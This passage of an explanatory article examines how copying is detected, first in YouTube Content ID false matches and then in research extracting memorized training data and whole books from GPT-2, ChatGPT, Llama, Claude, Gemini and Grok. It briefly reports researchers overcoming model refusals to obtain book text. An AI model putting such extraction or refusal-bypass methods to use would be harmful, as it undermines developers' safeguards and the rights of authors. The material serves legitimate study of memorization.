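In 2015 Sebastian Tomczak, who blogs about sound and technology, uploaded ten hours of white noise he had made himself. By January 2018 the video had drawn five copyright claims, and the claimants had chosen to take the advertising revenue. *Ten Hours of Static Gets Five Copyright Notices*, by the digital rights group EFF, reports that Google dropped the claims, which Tomczak attributed to publicity.

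Techdirt's *White Noise On YouTube Gets FIVE Separate Copyright Claims* reports that a ten-hour video of white noise drew five claims from four claimants, one of whom claimed two different works. Several of the claimants represented people who make noise for sleep or therapy. White noise contains many frequencies at equal intensity, so one stretch sounds like any other, and ten hours of it, at one slice every 10 milliseconds, gives a matching system 3.6 million slices in which to find a resemblance. When a passage matches several unrelated works, as it did here, the match cannot identify a source. An overseer can check for this by looking at all the hits in a catalogue instead of only the best one.

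### A pianist plays Bach

In September 2018 the pianist James Rhodes posted a video on Facebook of himself playing part of Bach's first Partita. Sony Music claimed 47 seconds of it, and Facebook, which has its own matching system, muted the video. Rhodes replied that it was "my own performance of Bach", but Sony rejected the dispute. He got the sound back after complaining on Twitter and writing to Sony executives, as EFF's *Sony Finally Admits It Doesn’t Own Bach* recounts.

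YouTube made the same mistake in 2017, when it blocked a video by Valentina Lisitsa because 90 seconds of another Bach partita supposedly matched Glenn Gould's recording. Lebrecht (2017), in *Sony are hassling Youtube users*, also describes a Mozart performance that Hai-Kyung Suh had filmed the month before, which Sony claimed as the work of Lili Kraus, who died in 1986.

These passages are distinctive, unlike the noise, and the likeness was real, because two pianists who play the same score produce the same notes in the same order. But Bach's music is in the public domain, so Sony could own only a particular recording, and the shared notes were no evidence that Rhodes had used it. The timing could have helped show whether he had. A copied recording keeps a constant offset from the original, while a pianist who plays 1% faster drifts almost half a second away over 47 seconds. A filter that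 tolerates such drift, so that it can catch tracks sped up to avoid detection, discards evidence that could have cleared Rhodes.

Dates can also show that a performer did not copy the recording Content ID matched. In one example from the audit, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a recording from 2010, which is too recent to have been its source.

### Birdsong

The third case began in February 2012 with a video about picking a wild salad. The uploader, eeplox, had deliberately used no music, and the only sound like music was birdsong in the background. Content ID attributed the birdsong to Rumblefish, a music licensing company. When eeplox disputed the claim, someone at Rumblefish reviewed the video and upheld the claim. The notice, which he quotes in *YouTube Identifies Birdsong As Copyrighted Music*, said that the content owners had "reviewed your video and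 confirmed their claims".

His complaint spread on the discussion sites Slashdot and Reddit, and Rumblefish gave up the claim. In The Next Web's *Rumblefish CEO explains why a YouTube video with chirping birds was hit* (2012), its chief executive, Paul Anthony, described "two points of failure", the automatic match and the review. He could not explain the match beyond saying that YouTube had identified a composition by one of the company's artists. If that track contained recorded birds, the catalogue entry was at fault, because it would match real birds anywhere. Otherwise, the algorithm was at fault.

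The failed review is more troubling, since human review is the usual remedy for a bad match. Anthony told The Daily Dot that Rumblefish had 5.3 million files in the catalogue, and he blamed a reviewer who had not checked the video properly. Anyone who listened to both the video and the track should have noticed that one of them was birdsong. A reviewer who only confirms that the software reported a match adds no evidence that the match is correct.

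### When the catalogue is wrong

Content ID's catalogue is not reliable enough to justify treating a matching entry as the original. YouTube relies on rights holders to say what they own and where, and it does not ask when a copyright expires. Arnórsson and colleagues found a composition that Joseph Haydn wrote more than 200 years ago listed under the name of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. One claimant made 81 of the 417 claims on the classical sample. The researchers consider its claims consistent with "copyfraud", the false assertion of copyright over works that are free to use.

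Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, had the same problem on a smaller scale when he tried to publish free recordings for teaching. His first video drew a claim in under three minutes. He then opened a separate account to test public domain music, and it soon drew claims too, as Washington Free Beacon's *The Empire Strikes Bach* reports.

A catalogue entry can also identify a work correctly but claim it in a country where it is in the public domain. The auditors uploaded early 20th-century compositions that copyright still protects in the European Union. Of the claims on works that had entered the public domain in the United States, 49% still applied in that country.

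All of these faults can occur even when the software matches correctly. Better matching would make some of them worse, because it would find more uploads that resemble a wrongly claimed work. The auditors could not see the reference files, so they could not always tell whether the match was wrong or the reference file was mislabelled. An overseer who can open the matched work should check who made it, when, and whether an older work contains the same passage. EFF describes a similar problem, where two people use the same piece of free music and the filter matches one person's work to the other's. Whoever registered first then looks like the owner, even though neither copied the other.

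### Do AI music services screen their outputs?

Some services now use fingerprinting, but mostly describe using it for purposes other than checking what their models generate. Suno's *Ensuring Content Integrity* says the company checks the recordings users upload, with technology from the identification company Audible Magic. This can stop a user from uploading a protected recording, but it does not check the model's output. Wieduwilt (2026), in *Suno's product chief details its AI safeguards*, reports that in June 2026 the product chief presented copyright safeguards as central to how the company builds its service.

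Udio, a competitor, agreed in April 2025 to register a fingerprint of every track its users generate. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management* reports that this lets streaming services and distributors recognise a track as Udio's. Audible Magic (2025) also advertised the partnership as a way to check for infringements. The announcement gives no figures for how many outputs matched an existing song, how many of those Udio withheld, or how many matches were mistaken.

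Such figures would be hard to interpret without knowing what the check compares. A search for matching recordings would probably have flagged none of GEMA's six exhibits, because Suno had generated new recordings with their own voices and instruments. A melody search might have caught "Forever Young", while also flagging some tunes that nobody owns. Registering outputs also adds them to the catalogue, so if the check misses a memorized melody in a generated track, a later match with that track's fingerprint will lead to Udio instead of the songwriter.

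## GPT-2 and ChatGPT: checking for copied text without the training data

YouTube can search for copied recordings because rights holders supply the originals. Researchers who test language models seldom have the originals, because most developers do not publish their training data. In two well-known studies, researchers worked around this by collecting a large amount of a model's output and looking for passages that already existed elsewhere.

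Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020; published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021). OpenAI had released the model but not its training data, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because those pages were public, the researchers assumed that a web search could find any passage GPT-2 had memorized.

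### From 600,000 outputs to 1,800 candidates

The researchers generated three sets of 200,000 outputs of 256 tokens each. These were too many to look up by hand, so the researchers ranked the outputs by how likely they were to be memorized and checked a selection from near the top.

The simplest ranking used perplexity, one of the measures of uncertainty that the Munich judges mentioned. If the model gives token $x_i$ the probability $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, then for a text of $n$ tokens

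$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 100 if every token has a probability of one in 100. A low perplexity is a reason to look more closely, but GPT-2 also predicted the numbers from 1 to 100 and repetitions of "I love you" very well. In two of the three sets, only 9% and 3% of the outputs chosen by perplexity proved to be memorized.

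Comparing GPT-2's perplexity on a text with a second measure of the text's predictability worked much better. One such measure was the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2, which has less capacity to memorize. Another was the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common program. "I love you" repeated twenty times compresses to a small fraction of its length, so GPT-2 could predict it easily without having been trained on it. If GPT-2 easily predicts a text that zlib can hardly compress, GPT-2 is more likely to have been trained on that text.

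| Ranking by GPT-2's perplexity | Memorized, out of 300 checked |
|---|---|
| On its own | 51 |
| Lowest average over any 50 tokens | 119 |
| Compared with a medium-sized GPT-2 | 116 |
| Compared with a small GPT-2 | 141 |
| Compared with the same text in lower case | 135 |
| Compared with the compressed size | 172 |

Ranking by compression had the best hit rate, up to 67% in one set, but it mostly found common material such as news headlines and software licences. It found only one random-looking string of the kind used for identification codes, while rankings using the two smaller models found 13 and 10. An auditor worried about obscure works should probably not choose a ranking by its hit rate alone.

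### Google, then OpenAI

The researchers applied each of the six rankings to each of the three sets, which produced 18 lists. They took 100 outputs from the top 1,000 of each list, skipping near-duplicates. One of four authors then searched Google for text from each output and marked it as memorized if a non-trivial string matched a web page exactly. The researchers also sent all 1,800 outputs to OpenAI, which checked whether the three-token sequences in each output occurred close together in the training data. After these checks, the researchers had 604 different memorized outputs.

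Carlini and colleagues give the success rate as 33.5%, or 604 out of 1,800. That is a little too low, because some outputs appeared on several lists and were counted each time in the 1,800 but only once in the 604. If repeats are counted in both figures, 734 of the 1,800 were memorized, or 41%.

Some of the rest may also have been copied. OpenAI's check could confirm that a suspected passage was memorized, but the researchers say it could not reveal memorized passages they had missed. Several outputs contained web addresses that led to real pages, but the researchers did not count these because they could not find a source GPT-2 might have learned them from. GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the web. The researchers recognised it only because Google still had cached copies, and a later search might have found nothing.

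### A stand-in for the training data

Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated the search in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They combined four public collections of text that other groups had assembled for training language models, about nine terabytes in all. They counted an output as memorized if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this collection and the passage was varied enough to exclude lists of numbers and repeated spaces.

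The researchers based the 50-token rule on a kind of negative control. They took news articles written after the largest text collections were compiled and looked for overlaps between the articles and the collections. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but 50 tokens may be too low for contracts or computer code, where people reuse much longer stock passages.

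Nasr and colleagues automatically checked a billion tokens of GPT-2's output and found 165,628 different 50-token sequences from the web. This count is not directly comparable with the earlier 604, since one copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 such sequences. But when they repeated the earlier method on models with public training data, they concluded that the counts had been low mostly because outputs were hard to check, not because models rarely copied. They also recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT.

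### How a suffix array works

Reading nine terabytes from beginning to end for every query would take far too long. The researchers instead used a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of what follows. For "to be or not to be", the list looks like this:

| Order | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
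| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so "to be" takes up the last two rows and starts at words 5 and 1. A computer finds them by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeating. Even with 5 trillion entries, this takes only about 43 steps.

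The list also shows how much of a phrase occurs in the text when the whole phrase does not. For example, "to be happy" would fall between rows 5 and 6. One of the two neighbouring rows always begins with the longest match, which here is "to be".

A suffix array makes searches fast but needs more storage. The array for the nine terabytes was 45 terabytes, and building and searching it took three weeks on a large computer.

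### What the index missed

Nasr and colleagues estimated how complete their index was by testing smaller versions of it. When they searched only a random 200 gigabytes of the index, they found slightly under 20% of the matches they had found with all of it. From how the number of matches grew with the size of the index, they estimated that doubling it would add only about 20% more, so the index seemed nearly complete.

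The researchers then took 494 ChatGPT outputs, cut them into 50-token pieces and searched Google for each piece by hand. The search found matches for 150 of the outputs, while the index had found matches for only 70.

The estimate was wrong because it assumed that any new text would resemble what the index already held. A collection's contents matter as well as its size, and one collection of about a terabyte produced fewer matches than another of 400 gigabytes. Scoring also explains part of the gap, because the people counted nearly verbatim matches and the index search did not.

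If the web search found everything that the index did, then 80 of the 424 outputs without a match in the index were online, almost one in five. If the web search was also always right, the index caught 47% of the copies. If one original output in 1,000 contained a 50-token match by accident, a match in the index would then multiply the odds of copying by about 470, while a miss would only roughly halve them (a factor of 0.53). Web searches miss private documents and many texts behind paywalls, so a miss in the index is probably even weaker evidence against copying.

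As with YouTube's catalogue, the gaps matter less for popular material, because a passage with many copies online is more likely than an obscure short story to be in the index at least once.

A match does not always identify the source of the text. For example, GPT-2 memorized the entire MIT licence, a standard software licence that appears thousands of times online.

### Searching the real training data

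Auditors no longer have to build such an index themselves. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes suffix arrays built for 5 trillion tokens of open text, with an online search page. The engine takes under 20 milliseconds on average to count how often a phrase appears in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Infini-gram mini*, 2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable with a compressed index less than half the size of the text. Searches are slower, and a query of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. They estimate that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds about 1,000 terabytes, so even their index covers less than 5% as much text.

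For a few models, a reviewer can search the actual training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes everything it trains its OLMo models on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's response with all of this data, which contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest verbatim match from each point in the response, keeps long matches made of uncommon words, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length.

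OLMoTrace ends every match at a full stop or a line break, so a copied paragraph appears as several shorter matches, and the reader has to notice that they come from the same document. The matching document may not be the original. In one example, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool traced them to fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo shouts that line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction was probably quoting it. The tool's developers warn against assuming that a matching document caused the output.

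Even a search of all the training data that finds no match does not show that the model composed a passage itself. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and listed 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages.

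In some cases the training data still contained near-duplicates or shorter pieces of the passage. In others the passage was predictable, like a counting sequence. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, only about 1% of the completions remained. An auditor who finds no exact match should therefore look for near copies and consider whether the passage was easy to guess before drawing a conclusion.

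### How small edits hide a copy

If a model copies 500 tokens but changes every fiftieth one, the passage is 98% identical to the original. Its longest unbroken match is only 49 tokens, however, so the 50-token rule does not flag it. Real cases can be far below the threshold. The two descriptions of Italy in the New York Times and Guardian reviews share at most five words in a row, even when punctuation is ignored.

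*OLMoTrace* has the same trouble with edited computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables, where each new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did better than the study's own method on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable, but much worse on snippets of more than 15 tokens, even though longer copies should be easier to trace. The longer snippets contained more renamed variables, and the fragments between them matched many unrelated programs.

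Newer search tools can match text despite some changes in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and allows for replaced, added and missing words. It found test questions in training data that exact search had missed. However, a looser search also accepts more accidental matches. On the paper's scale, where 1 is an exact match, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62. An auditor would need negative controls to set the threshold.

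Lowering the length threshold for exact matches causes the same problem. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) searched for matching strings of 50 characters instead of 50 tokens (usually 150 to 200 characters). Some matches were rare memorized strings, but others were common phrases. Almost every text they examined, whether by a model or a person, shared a 30-character string with the web. About 2.5% of the models' outputs shared a string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% shared one of 1,000.

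The researchers took two precautions that an auditor could copy. They discounted anything that appeared in the user's prompt, since a model can repeat a quotation without having memorized it. They also ran the same search on texts that people had written for similar tasks after the models' training ended. The typical human text contained no 50-character matches. In film reviews written by people, however, an average of over 7% of the text fell within such matches, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Even a control group can contain copies, so someone should read its longest matches before using it to set an error rate.

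### Web pages that quote the model

A live web search can also find pages newer than the output. Nasr and colleagues print several pages of ChatGPT's output in an appendix, including a review of a children's fantasy novel. Anyone who searches for a sentence from that review today may find an exact match in the study and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT copied the sentence from it.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study, describes the index as text that was online before ChatGPT existed, which would rule out such mistakes. But three of the four collections in the index came out in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so whether it does depends on when their compilers gathered the pages. Aerni and colleagues used an index that ends in March 2022, before the release of any model they tested. The index behind *Infini-gram mini* carries a greater risk of these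 mistakes, because 28 of its 46 terabytes come from web crawls between January and March 2025.

An auditor therefore has to find out when the matching text first appeared. A model can have memorized the text only if it existed before training ended. If the AI tool searches the web, as Preston's reportedly did, the text only has to be older than the output. A recent page may reprint something much older, so its date alone does not rule out memorization.

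Researchers can avoid both the gaps in an index and the problem of dates by deciding in advance which works to test for. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) chose well-known books and compared the output of four commercial models directly with the full text of each book.

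## Books extracted from language models: how much matching text rules out chance

When a model's weights are public, as those of Meta's Llama models are, a researcher who has the full text of a book can calculate how likely the model is to write any passage of it. The calculation doesn't require the model to generate any text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) did this for 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 ebooks that several developers used for training.

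### The probability of a passage

The standard test for memorization takes 100 tokens of a text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 when it always picks the most probable next token. The result is a yes or a no. Cooper and colleagues instead calculate how probable the correct continuation is. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so for a correct continuation $x_1, \dots, x_n$

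$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{prefix}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Running the model once over the passage gives each token's probability, and the product of these probabilities, $p$, shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, which is very high for ordinary prose, a 50-token passage has a probability of about 0.5%. The researchers count a passage as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens requires an average (geometric mean) of about 87% per token.

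A yes-or-no test would miss the *Great Gatsby* passage that Llama 1 13B produces one time in seven. The probability also shows roughly how many attempts it takes to get the text. The larger Llama 1 30B produces a *Gatsby* quotation with a probability of 35.2%, so someone who repeats the prompt should see the exact text after about three tries.

To cover a whole book, the researchers move the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which makes about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then report coverage, the share of the book's text, measured in characters, that falls inside at least one continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

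| Model | Book | $p$ at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
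| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on both books. Results for most of the 200 books resemble those for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, and an average over the collection hides the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. An auditor who samples at random from a large collection could easily miss a book like that.

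Each test behind the 91% coverage figure supplies the 50 tokens just before the passage being tested, so the figure does not mean that anyone can get 91% of the book in one go. However, when the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the opening chapter of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

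Coverage also depends on how much of the book the tester includes in the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 12.5% with 50 tokens of preceding text and nearly 80% with 800. Low coverage from a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized a book.

### Adding up the near misses

This calculation counts only exact copies. The near-verbatim probability of a passage is the sum of the probabilities of every continuation within a set distance of the original, and there are far too many to add up one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it by at most two tokens. Sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 attempts for a passage that the model produces with probability 0.1%.

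In their 2026 paper on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues avoid both problems by following only the most probable continuations. Their program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens, and again keeps the best 20. After the last token it has up to 800 complete continuations, each with its exact probability, and it adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a near-verbatim match, because it counts only real matches and the program may have dropped others along the way. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

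The shortcut works because memorized text can depart from the model's most likely token at only a few positions. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, and $0.5^{10}$ is below 0.1%, so a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can include no more than nine such departures. For the *Gatsby* passage that the model reproduces exactly with a probability of 0.1431, the program finds a probability of at least 0.716 for near-verbatim reproduction.

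An exact-match test can fail because of trivial differences. In one *Gatsby* passage, Llama 2 70B puts a space after a dash where the reference has none, and it produces that version with a probability of 0.777. Across the novel, 1,606 passages pass the 0.1% threshold only when near-verbatim versions count, and the sampling method used could never produce 1,289 of them exactly. For the OLMo 2 models, the extraction rate on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after their training cutoff stayed close to zero even with five edits allowed, so looser matching let in few chance matches in that test.

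### Scoring the output of commercial models

Commercial chatbots return text without these probabilities, so Ahmed and colleagues had four commercial models write at length and compared the output with the books. They tested 13 books, two of them in the public domain, in August and September 2025. They had to overcome refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. The only text they supplied from each book was a short piece of its opening.

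Their score, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that reappear in long, closely matching passages in the right order. A program calculates it in five steps:

1. Find the runs of words that are identical in the book and the output.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by at most one word.
3. Discard everything shorter than 20 matching words.
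4. Join what remains if the gaps are at most ten words and differ by at most three.
5. Discard everything shorter than 100 matching words, then divide the number of matching words left by the length of the book.

Suppose that a 1,000-word story and a model's output share five runs of words:

| Run | Words in the story | Length | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–60 | 60 | Joined to B, because only word 61 differs ("Mum" became "Mom") |
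| B | 62–100 | 39 | A and B together have 99 matching words |
| C | 109–160 | 52 | Joined to A and B in step 4, making 151 |
| D | 400–415 | 16 | Discarded in step 3 |
| E | 700–779 | 80 | Discarded in step 5 |

Near-verbatim recall is 151 / 1,000, or 15.1%. Counting every matching run would have given 24.7%. The 80 words of run E were very probably copied too, but the researchers exclude them because they would rather miss some copying than count a chance match. The score also doesn't count repeated passages and may miss text that the model produces in the wrong order.

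For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, near-verbatim recall was 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other combinations of model and book gave 10% or less. The longest near-verbatim passages, in words, show how much a low percentage can conceal:

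| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but that is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1's recall for *Harry Potter* was 4.0%, or about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. It then refused to continue, so its score depends on when it stopped as well as on what it had memorized.

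The researchers mostly report the best run for each model and book, and their settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. GEMA also showed the Munich court its best recordings, and that selection made a chance match more likely. Selecting the best runs hardly changes the likelihood of a chance match for the books, because 6,658 matching words would not occur by accident in any plausible number of runs.

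GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones*, but its output was not necessarily original. The model wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar faces the Others in the snow, using the novel's characters and much of its plot but no long run of its words. A court might still find that scene infringing. Alex Preston's review would also score zero, despite its borrowed description of Italy.

### How long a match has to be

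Whether a match of a given length could be an accident depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose that a model which has not memorized a passage gives its tokens an average probability of $g$ (again a geometric mean). It produces $n$ tokens exactly with probability $g^n$. To bring that down to $\alpha$, the match must be at least

$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln g}$$

tokens long. For a chance of one in a million:

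| Average probability per token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 62 |
| 90% | 132 |
| 99% | 1,375 |

Ahmed and colleagues' minimum of 100 words is about 130 tokens. Even if a model could guess each token of a text correctly nine times out of ten, it would match that many in a row by chance only about once in a million attempts. Novels are much less predictable. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which came out after the Llama 3.1 models' training cutoff. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable of some 62,000 passages had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion, which works out at just under 50% per token. That figure does not justify a 20-token rule, though, because short stretches within a passage can be far more predictable than the whole.

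### What can fool a length threshold

When a model assigns each token a 99% probability, even a match of several hundred tokens can be an accident. For example, a model that has learned Roman numerals can continue a numbered list for pages, and the result will match any book that contains the same list.

Templates are nearly as predictable. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth et al., 2024) divides memorized text into three groups. Models recite passages that occur many times in the training data, reconstruct boilerplate from a general pattern, and recollect other passages that occur there only rarely. A recited passage is memorized, but it may have come from any of hundreds of pages. The model might have been able to produce a reconstructed passage without training on that exact text. A long recollected passage is the best evidence that the model learned from a particular work.

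Software licences belong in the first two groups. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a search for documents that a small OLMo 2 model had memorized from its training data. The test was whether the model, given the first 25 tokens of a document, produced the next 25. Many of the documents it completed were licences and other boilerplate, including a copyright line that credits only "the original author or authors".

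Famous quotations can make a model appear to have trained on a book that it never saw. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data contained no whole books under copyright, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model could complete passages in four small areas. Coates quotes the King James Bible in one and Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention in another, and Phi 4 plausibly memorized these words from other sources. The same can happen with an author's own sentences. The seven largest models in the study, from several companies, all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote.

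A prompt can also supply the text itself. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked an OLMo 2 model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it, and it succeeded equally often with both. That test obviously can't show memorization, but some published methods have a subtler version of the same problem. One method searches for a prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. It finds such a prompt for hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take," but also for a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made at the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

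### Completing text that researchers had removed

After Liu and colleagues deleted passages from the training data and retrained their models, the models still completed about 40% of those passages. This does not seem to undermine extraction as evidence, because the test was fairly short, with 25 tokens supplied and 25 to complete, and the researchers found near-duplicates in the training data for every passage they checked in a random sample of those still completed. They found no case in which a model had composed a passage creatively and matched the original by chance.

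They then showed that a model can learn a text from damaged copies alone. In one test, they took a recent post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, created up to 2,000 versions with random tokens scattered through them, and trained existing models further on these versions. Even the smallest model reproduced the post word for word when about half the tokens in each version were random. A search of that training data for a long exact match would have found nothing.

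Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-duplicate has, for practical purposes, trained on the text. They are right that Liu's experiments do not show models producing long, distinctive passages without training on similar text, but Liu and colleagues never claimed that models do this. They were disputing the rule that a text counts as training data only if some fixed number of its tokens appears in a row in the training set, and the damaged copies are a good argument against that rule.

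### Books that a model cannot have seen

Reviewers can compare a text with negative controls, such as books published after the model's training, to identify accidental matches without guessing how predictable the text is. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* turns this comparison into a rule. The reviewer scores 999 control passages and, to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, counts a new passage as memorized only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest control. If the new passage is no different from the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of ranking in the top ten. The lowest rate that 999 controls allow is 0.1%, so a stricter rate requires more of them.

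The controls have to resemble the works being tested. For a book, Cooper and colleagues use a newer book by the same author, so Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* is the control for *The Hunger Games*. New books can still contain old text, as *Sunrise on the Reaping* does when it repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", so the researchers removed such quotations from the controls and used the highest remaining score as the threshold. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B memorized 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Coates's book. A fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one passage above its threshold.

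These thresholds range from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$, and each comes from a single control book, so their error rates can't be estimated. The researchers also left quotations in the books they tested, so a line from the Bible would count as memorized. However, the results do not depend much on the exact threshold. With thresholds 100,000 times higher, the three figures are still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

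Ahmed and colleagues had a weaker control. They used one novel, *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, published in July 2025, and none of the four models continued its opening closely enough for the main test to begin, so the control was never scored. The models also failed at this stage with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3, so failure there does not distinguish a book that a model never saw from one that it saw but did not memorize. The *Harry Potter* matches are long enough to make up for this weakness. For a passage not much over 100 words, such as Gemini's 138 from *A Game of Thrones*, a control with several new novels would have been useful.

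### When a model contains a copy

A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ can count as memorized even though no one will ever see the model produce it. A 95% chance of getting it would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if a tester could also obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that counts as memorized falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if near-verbatim versions are included.

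That gap could decide whether the model itself is a copy of the book. The US Copyright Act requires a copy to be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it. Lemley and Cooper point out that earlier technologies met this requirement predictably. An MP3 file leaves out part of the sound but plays the same way every time, whereas a model may produce a passage on one attempt and something else on the next. They expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. When they gave the model the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it named some of the book's characters but wrote a different text.

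This is a prediction about courts, and Lemley and Cooper themselves call the result unsatisfying as policy. They disclose that Lemley has represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including Kadrey and other authors' suit against Meta, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. The approach would help AI companies with most books, but Lemley also co-wrote the paper reporting the *Harry Potter* result, which is awkward for Meta.

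A harder problem is that whether extraction is "straightforward" depends on the method as well as the model. A passage that takes a thousand attempts to extract by sampling may appear on the first attempt when a program searches for the most probable continuation. If courts adopt this test, a model could begin to count as containing a copy of a book because someone published a better extraction method, even though the model's weights had not changed.

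## Signs of memorization that need no original, and texts planted in advance

The book studies all tested models against texts the researchers already had. An overseer who has only a suspicious output can still test the model that wrote it. If the model memorized the passage, it should predict the words more easily than their content would explain.

### Perplexity

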